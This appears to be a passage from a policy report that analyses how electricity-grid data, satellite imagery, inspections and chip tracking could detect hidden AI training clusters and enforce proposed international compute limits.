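Theft is hard to detect because the utility estimates ordinary losses. China's State Grid treats losses of up to 7% as normal for the area served by one transformer, according to a patent that Parshall cites. Theft of 26 kW amounts to 19,000 kWh a month. If ordinary losses are 3%, that theft would push total losses past 7% only in an area that uses less than 475,000 kWh a month, an average of 650 kW. In an area that uses more, the utility could mistake the theft for ordinary losses.

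Looking for sudden changes avoids much of this uncertainty, because an error in the estimated losses is the same before and after a load switches on. Parshall tried this on part of Caltech's electricity network. After subtracting the metered loads, the remaining power typically varied by about 4 to 5 kW, so a 26 kW jump would usually stand out. But ordinary equipment also caused a jump of 19 to 24 kW about once a day, which leaves little margin for telling the two apart. A cluster that was already running when monitoring began would look like part of the normal losses until it stopped or restarted.

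The Caltech meters also took a reading every second. To calculate the balance on a feeder, a utility would have to combine readings from more than a thousand customer meters that report every 15 minutes or every hour, with clocks that don't quite agree. Parshall found no public measurement of the smallest theft that utilities can detect at the feeder level.

An energy balance finds only electricity that customer meters don't record. If the operator pays for a cluster's power, its use appears in both the supply and the customer readings and cancels out, whether the cluster has its own meter or shares a larger customer's. For a cluster hidden inside a declared data center, Parshall suggests combining grid records with power monitoring inside the facility, such as the meter analysis that Kimpson and colleagues propose.

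### How British Columbia reduced electricity theft

British Columbia provides the best precedent for finding many small hidden loads. Illegal cannabis growers there were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, according to the provincial utility, BC Hydro. That averages 97 MW, but was only about 1.6% of the utility's sales.

Each site drew about as much power as a small training cluster. Police files suggest that a typical grower who stole power ran 36 lamps of about 1,000 watts each for 12 to 18 hours a day. From this, Parshall estimates that there were 3,000 to 4,800 sites, or 1,200 to 1,700 if ventilation and cooling used as much power as in a US model of such farms. BC Hydro had been catching only about 400 to 600 thefts a year.

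The utility then installed smart meters and built an energy balance for its 1,482 main feeders. By December 2015 the balance used 9,116 measurement points, mostly devices already on the grid. Investigators followed up the largest discrepancies on site. BC Hydro reports that theft fell by more than 80%, although an opposition politician disputed its figures.

Energy balancing can explain little of the early part of that decline. Theft had been falling since 2012, but BC Hydro began adding grid devices only in October 2014, after it had introduced smart meters and analysis of their data, and it started balancing across feeders later still. The case therefore shows that a utility can greatly reduce the number of loads of this size within a few years, even when there are thousands, but it is weaker evidence for energy balancing. It provides no evidence about customers who pay for their electricity.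 BC Hydro said that more than 60% of illegal growers stole their electricity, so up to 40% of them would have left no gap in the energy balance.

### How many buildings to inspect

Neither of these searches works well for a small cluster that shares a large customer's meter. Parshall assumes that a cluster can go unnoticed if its host site uses at least five times as much power, and estimates that about 235,000 US sites are large enough to hide a 16-chip cluster. Inspectors could visit these sites at random. They can calculate how many visits they need from the number of possible hosts (N), the number of clusters hidden among them (S), and the desired probability of finding at least one (g).

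1. If inspectors visit k different hosts, each cluster's host is in the sample with probability k/N.
2. The chance that they miss all S clusters is about (1 − k/N)^S.
3. That chance has to equal 1 − g, so k = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)].

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 131 clusters of 16 chips running for two years. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, inspectors would have to visit 1 − 0.05^(1/131) = 2.26% of the hosts. That is about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

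A useful shortcut is k ≈ 3N/S, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The number of visits is proportional to the number of possible hosts and inversely proportional to the number of clusters, so large runs are much easier to catch than small ones:

| Training run | 16-chip clusters | Visits a year if inspectors know the cluster size | Visits a year if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
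| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

The last column is more realistic, because inspectors wouldn't know whether to look for many small clusters or a few large ones. Even then, catching a 10²⁶ FLOP run takes less than a quarter of OSHA's workload, but catching a 10²⁵ FLOP run takes more than OSHA's entire workload.

Rushing the run wouldn't help the operator much in avoiding detection. Finishing in six months instead of two years would take four times as many clusters, so inspectors would need only a quarter as many visits to find one. They would also have a quarter of the time, so they would need about the same number of visits per year.

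On average, the 5,300 visits would find three of the 131 clusters. Stopping the run would therefore depend on tracing the rest from the first one found, for example through purchase records or network connections. If all the clusters were running from the start, inspectors would have a 77% chance of finding at least one within the first year.

The probability of getting caught could also deter an operator from starting. In a simple model that Parshall takes from the theory of inspections, cheating is worthwhile only if

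probability of getting caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

At a 95% detection rate, the gain from the model would have to exceed 19 times the penalty for the risk to be worthwhile. An operator who expects a frontier model to be enormously valuable might still take that risk, so Parshall recommends aiming for a higher detection rate in that case.

### Where the calculation could fail

The assumed number of clusters is probably cautious. Parshall gets 131 by assuming that the chips run at 40% of their 8-bit peak for two years without interruption. With 20% utilization and 15% downtime, the same run would need about 310 clusters, and inspectors could find one with around 1,100 visits a year. Rahman's simulation, with slower connections and less memory, required 4,706 sites for the same compute, and inspectors could find one of those with about 75 visits a year.

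More efficient chips would have the opposite effect, because more customers would be large enough to hide a cluster with the same compute.

The estimate of possible hosts also assumes that inspectors have already found every cluster that uses more than a fifth of its host's power. Allowing for the clusters that the simple energy-use rule missed would increase the number of visits 1.9-fold.

Inspections can also fail. If a visit to the right building finds the cluster only half the time, inspectors need twice as many visits, or about 5,300 a year. Imperfect screening raises that to about 10,000, still a third of OSHA's total. For a run at a single site, failed visits increase the number needed by a larger factor. Fewer than a thousand US sites could conceal a 2,048-chip cluster, so 329 perfect inspections a year would be enough. At a 50% success rate, inspectors would have to go through the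 whole list more than four times, which takes 1,525 visits a year.

These figures assume that each visit has an independent chance of success, but one operator would probably set up all its sites similarly. If the inspectors' methods fail at one site, they may fail at all of them. If there were a 50% chance that the methods don't work at any site, the probability of detection could not exceed 50%, however many sites the inspectors visit. Testing the methods on mock clusters would therefore be more useful than adding visits.

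Parshall also leaves out power generated off the grid, so none of the counts above cover a cluster with its own supply. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as air permits, fuel deliveries or thermal images.

The final assumption is that nobody has falsified the grid data. This is reasonable when a government is investigating a private company, because the company can tamper with its own meter but not with the utility's equipment upstream. It isn't reasonable if the government is hiding the cluster.

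People may be the weakest point of a large secret network. Parshall expects each 16-chip cluster to need about one technician visit a year, and electricians and the hosts' staff could also notice the equipment. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that has drafted a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, argues that nobody could guarantee that every technician would stay silent. But that argument assumes tens of thousands of sites, and one or two technicians could maintain 131 sites. The treaty would protect whistleblowers, allow challenge inspections, and require countries to locate most existing chips at the start, which would leave fewer for a secret network.

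### Searching a rival state

A government that suspects another state of hiding a training cluster has far fewer ways to detect it. Koopmanschap and Barten classify satellites as the only physical detection method in their comparison that needs no cooperation. Aircraft need access to the other country's airspace, and monitoring electricity use requires help from its utilities.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) were more hopeful about electricity. They counted energy monitoring among the methods a state could use alone, because the state could obtain grid data through espionage. They also warned that coarse measurements might reveal only large violations. Stolen records might be enough to find a 10 MW load with no obvious owner. Searching for 26 kW loads would take readings from hundreds of thousands of customers, and the state would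 have nobody to send to suspicious buildings.

| | Own territory | Rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity data | Customer meters and feeders | Whatever intelligence agencies can obtain |
| Checking a suspicious site | Inspection, with a warrant if necessary | Satellite images, or a visit if a treaty allows it |
| Smallest cluster likely to be found | About 26 kW on its own meter | About 10 MW if nobody is hiding it |

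Chip sales also limit how large a hidden cluster could be. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace most of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for, which would be the upper limit for a single hidden cluster. That limit is too high to be of much use, because a million H100e could do about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, far more than any known training run.

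Smuggling makes the count especially uncertain for China. Epoch AI adds up public allegations of diverted or missing chips and gets almost 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Some of those chips may never have reached China, but Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total is higher, because most smuggling probably goes undetected. Even 300,000 H100e would fill three hidden sites at the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range of site sizes, or 30 at the bottom, though many of the chips may be in ordinary commercial data centers.

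Baker and colleagues therefore rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work to find hidden data centers in a rival state. These methods need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are. A 100,000 H100e data center needs builders, electricians, suppliers and operators, any of whom might reveal it. A site a tenth of that size needs far fewer people and is also close to the limit of what satellites can reliably detect.

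## Which compute limits could power evidence enforce?

Satellites can probably find an undisguised data center of about 10 MW, and a government searching its own grid might find a cluster of 26 kW. Whether that is enough to enforce a compute limit depends on how low the limit is. Current proposals would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, so breaking the strictest one takes a thousandth of the equipment needed to break the loosest.

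### The proposed limits

The strictest detailed proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Existing models could receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site.

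*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten list that figure as the threshold for an outright ban, but the original paper says only that crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny.

Two proposals would allow much larger runs. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025) proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) has the same cap.

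| Proposal | Ban above | Licensing, monitoring or scrutiny above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP, or a cluster of more than 16 H100e |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP/s, as examples |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP or 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s applies to the speed at which an AI system runs, not to the size of a training site. A large data center that serves many separate copies of a model could probably comply, so its power draw wouldn't show a violation. Aguirre's 10²⁷ FLOP limit counts the training run plus data preparation and the training of any larger model that generated the data, which may have happened years earlier in another building.

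Older proposals mostly set lower limits. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a moratorium above 10²⁴ FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Bilge that would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory.

The limits differ so much partly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the draft treaty originated, says it chose a low limit for this reason and because better algorithms will make a 10²⁴ FLOP model more capable by the time a treaty takes effect. MIRI accepts that higher limits are easier to monitor but gave this little weight. One commenter on its explanation objected that enforceability should be central, since no rule could stop a run that a single chip could finish in a day or so.

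### The 16-chip rule

The draft treaty also regulates chips directly. Owners would have to register any cluster with more than 16 H100e or 1,280 GB of accelerator memory (the total for 16 H100s) and keep it in a monitored facility. The memory threshold would make it harder to split a large run among many small clusters.

Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbps, or if they work together on a task. The drafters chose 25 Gbps because ordinary internet connections are slower. Two distant sites with a 10 Gbps link, as in the earlier DiLoCo example, would count as one cluster only under the third condition, and an inspector would have to know what the chips are doing to apply it.

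The treaty defines an H100e by its 16-bit rate or by its total processing power, the measure used in US export rules. The two measures give the same result for the H100 but not for newer chips. A Rubin counts as about four H100e by its 16-bit rate, but almost nine by total processing power if the treaty scores each chip in its highest-scoring number format, as the export rules do. Three Rubins would therefore be legal by the 16-bit rate but illegal by total processing power.

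### From a limit to a building

Suppose an operator trains for 100 days without interruption on H100s, at 40% of their dense 8-bit peak. Each chip then does 6.8 × 10²¹ FLOP and needs about 1.74 kW of facility power, assuming a peak PUE of 1.2. The first four rows of the table divide each limit by the FLOP per chip. The last two rows divide the rate by the chip's 8-bit peak.

| Limit | H100s | Facility power | Rubins | Facility power |
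|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 146,000 | 255 MW | 16,500 | 69 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 14,600 | 25 MW | 1,650 | 6.9 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,460 | 2.5 MW | 165 | 0.69 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 146 | 0.25 MW | 17 | 0.07 MW |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 50,500 | 88 MW | 5,700 | 24 MW |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 5,050 | 8.8 MW | 570 | 2.4 MW |

Even with the newest chips, a facility that could break the 10²⁷ limit would draw far more than the 10 MW that satellites can reliably detect. One that could break the 10²⁴ limit would draw about a fortieth of that with H100s, and with Rubins it would fill only a quarter of one rack. For a limit of 10²⁶, which California's SB 53 uses to define frontier models, the choice of chip alone determines whether the site is above or below 10 MW.

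The same calculation works for other assumptions:

facility power = 255 MW × (limit ÷ 10²⁷) × (100 days ÷ run length) × (40% ÷ utilization) ÷ efficiency relative to the H100

With 20% utilization and 15% downtime, which are more typical, every H100 figure for a training run would be 2.4 times as high. The 10²⁷ run would need 600 MW and the 10²⁴ run 0.6 MW. An inspector should still assume 40% utilization, because an operator who uses chips efficiently can hide the same run in a smaller building.

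The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* supports its limit on total FLOP. A cluster that peaks at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at 40% utilization. But 29 such clusters working together could reach that total in 100 days, and each would need less than 10 MW, so satellites might miss all of them.

It is also easy to be inconsistent when converting rate limits into chip counts. Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or 100 B200s, which is right only if the H100s use 16-bit numbers and the B200s use 4-bit ones. If both used 8-bit numbers, reaching that rate would take about 500 H100s or 200 B200s.

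### Slower runs need smaller buildings

An operator in no hurry can use fewer chips. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP:

| H100e | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | 2 years |

These times assume 50% utilization of the 8-bit peak, which is higher than all the measured MFU figures for large runs. At 20% utilization and 15% downtime, the 16-chip cluster would take almost six years. The smallest clusters are therefore less of a threat than the table suggests, but a cluster of a few hundred chips could still break the limit within months.

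MIRI notes that a two-year run would be unprecedented and that somebody might notice it. However, the draft treaty would also ban most research on better algorithms, and if that ban worked, it would remove one of the main reasons not to train slowly in a small building. If chips kept improving but algorithms did not, the longest worthwhile run by Parshall's rule would rise from about 260 days to 3.2 years. A 10²⁷ FLOP run of that length on H100s would need only 22 MW.

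### Low limits at large, known sites

Power evidence has a different weakness at known sites, where it can rule out very large training runs but could miss small ones. The 100 MW site full of H100s would take 255 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at 40% utilization, so its capacity alone would let an inspector rule out a run of that size within 100 days. The same site could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six hours, using 0.6 gigawatt-hours, or 0.25% of what it can consume in 100 days. Ordinary changes in the weather or customer demand could easily shift its electricity use by that much.

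Better accounting reduces the compute a site could hide, but not enough to enforce the draft treaty's limit. Even under the strictest conditions in the earlier estimate based on an A100, 29 times that limit could go undetected in the site's energy record over 100 days. The same record could rule out a hidden 10²⁷ FLOP run even under the weakest conditions.

A power meter is much stronger evidence that a site is off. Under the draft treaty, chips would have to stay switched off if nobody can monitor them well enough to use them safely, and inspectors would verify this. If a hall of H100s averaged 50 kW for 100 days, it used 120 megawatt-hours. Even if all of that energy had gone into training at the chips' peak speed, the total would be about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the treaty's limit. Inspectors would need a trustworthy meter and a check for generators and batteries, but no knowledge of the software.

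### When would a 10²⁷ FLOP run need less than 10 MW?

If compute per watt keeps growing about 1.4-fold a year, the power needed for any fixed amount of training will shrink at the same rate. The number of years until it reaches 10 MW is

years = ln(power today ÷ 10 MW) ÷ ln(yearly growth in compute per watt)

Starting from Rubins at the end of 2026 gives these dates for a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP:

| Assumptions | Power today | Below 10 MW |
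|---|---|---|
| 100 days, 40% utilization | 69 MW | 2032 |
| 100 days, 20% utilization, 15% downtime | 162 MW | 2035 |
| One year, 40% utilization | 19 MW | 2028 |
| Two years, 40% utilization | 9.5 MW | Already |

The growth rate is also uncertain. The date in the first row would be 2035 with 1.26-fold growth and 2030 with 1.63-fold growth. The length of the training run matters even more, so a treaty that relied on satellites alone might be unable to enforce even the highest proposed limit against an operator willing to train for longer.

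These dates assume that a violator can get the newest chips. If a treaty tracked all new chips, a hidden cluster would have to use older ones its owner had already bought or smuggled, and its power needs would stay the same. A 100-day run on H100s would still take 255 MW in 2032. Controlling chip production therefore also keeps satellite images useful.

Better algorithms could bring the date forward by leading regulators to lower the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and MIRI adds that more recent data suggest a faster decline. If regulators lowered the 10²⁷ limit threefold each year to keep up, the power needed to break it would fall more than fourfold a year, and the date in the first row would move from 2032 to early 2028.

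Al Ramiah and colleagues expect such revisions and propose that an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. Aguirre concedes that faster hardware will make any fixed limit apply to ever smaller clusters, possibly even single chips.

### What verification proposals use power evidence for

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that six include satellite surveillance and five include monitoring of power consumption to find hidden sites. The proposals by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues include neither and rely mainly on tracking chips and on controls built into the hardware. Aguirre's proposal would have benefited from using power evidence, because its limit is high enough for such evidence to work well today.

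Scher and colleagues treat unusual power consumption as a reason to inspect a site. For example, inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to check that none has secretly become a data center. They also expect governments to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence. They rate power monitoring as very useful for checking on another country's clusters of 10,000 H100e or more, but give it no role for clusters of 1,000 or fewer. A cluster of 1,000 H100e could exceed their proposed compute limit in 12 days.

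They rate power monitoring as only somewhat useful to a government looking for large clusters on its own territory, and again give it no role in finding small ones. That seems too pessimistic, because Parshall's evidence suggests that smart meters could reveal a 16-chip cluster with its own electricity account. Their rating is more reasonable for a rival state, where outsiders can't read the meters.

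Wasil and colleagues combine energy data and satellite images with inspections, a register of chips, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. The coarseness of energy measurements, which they warn about, is a serious problem for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but a minor one for a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers. They argue that hidden sites may be hard to find and that distributed training lets developers train one model across many sites. Chip production depends on a few companies. They suggest that inspectors might have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. If those were H100s, such a site would draw about 9 MW.

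For known sites, Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting". The operator keeps a record of what its chips did, and inspectors check it by rerunning samples of the work in a data center that both sides trust. The aim is to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Power readings could support the record, but they doubt that the readings alone could identify the work. Building a data center that rival states both trust would also be difficult.

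Baker and colleagues give outside evidence the smallest role of the four verification studies. In their comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten list satellite and aerial surveillance among Baker and colleagues' methods, but not the use of power consumption to search for hidden sites. Baker and colleagues would measure power inside declared facilities, as one of several checks on what the chips are doing.

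*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), compares methods that include satellites, aircraft and power monitoring for finding hidden sites, and power and network measurements for declared ones. It combines these with cameras, inspectors, chip tracking and interviews.

None of these proposals relies on power data or imagery alone to prove that a state is complying. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that this would be risky because, as limits fall, finding hidden sites becomes impractical before the other parts of verification do. Tracking new chips and supervising known sites stay practical for longer because they don't depend on finding hidden ones. If chip tracking works, inspectors need to search for hidden clusters only once, when the agreement starts. Koopmanschap and Barten still see value in combining power data with images, since a site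 that looks ordinary from above may use too much electricity for its size.

Power data is also useful as a trigger only if somebody can act on it. Under the draft treaty, foreign inspectors could make at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. The country would have to grant access within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's Executive Council had approved the inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. Twenty inspections might be enough to check the few unexplained loads large enough for a 10²⁷ FLOP run, but they would be far too few to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which an operator could break with a quarter of a megawatt.
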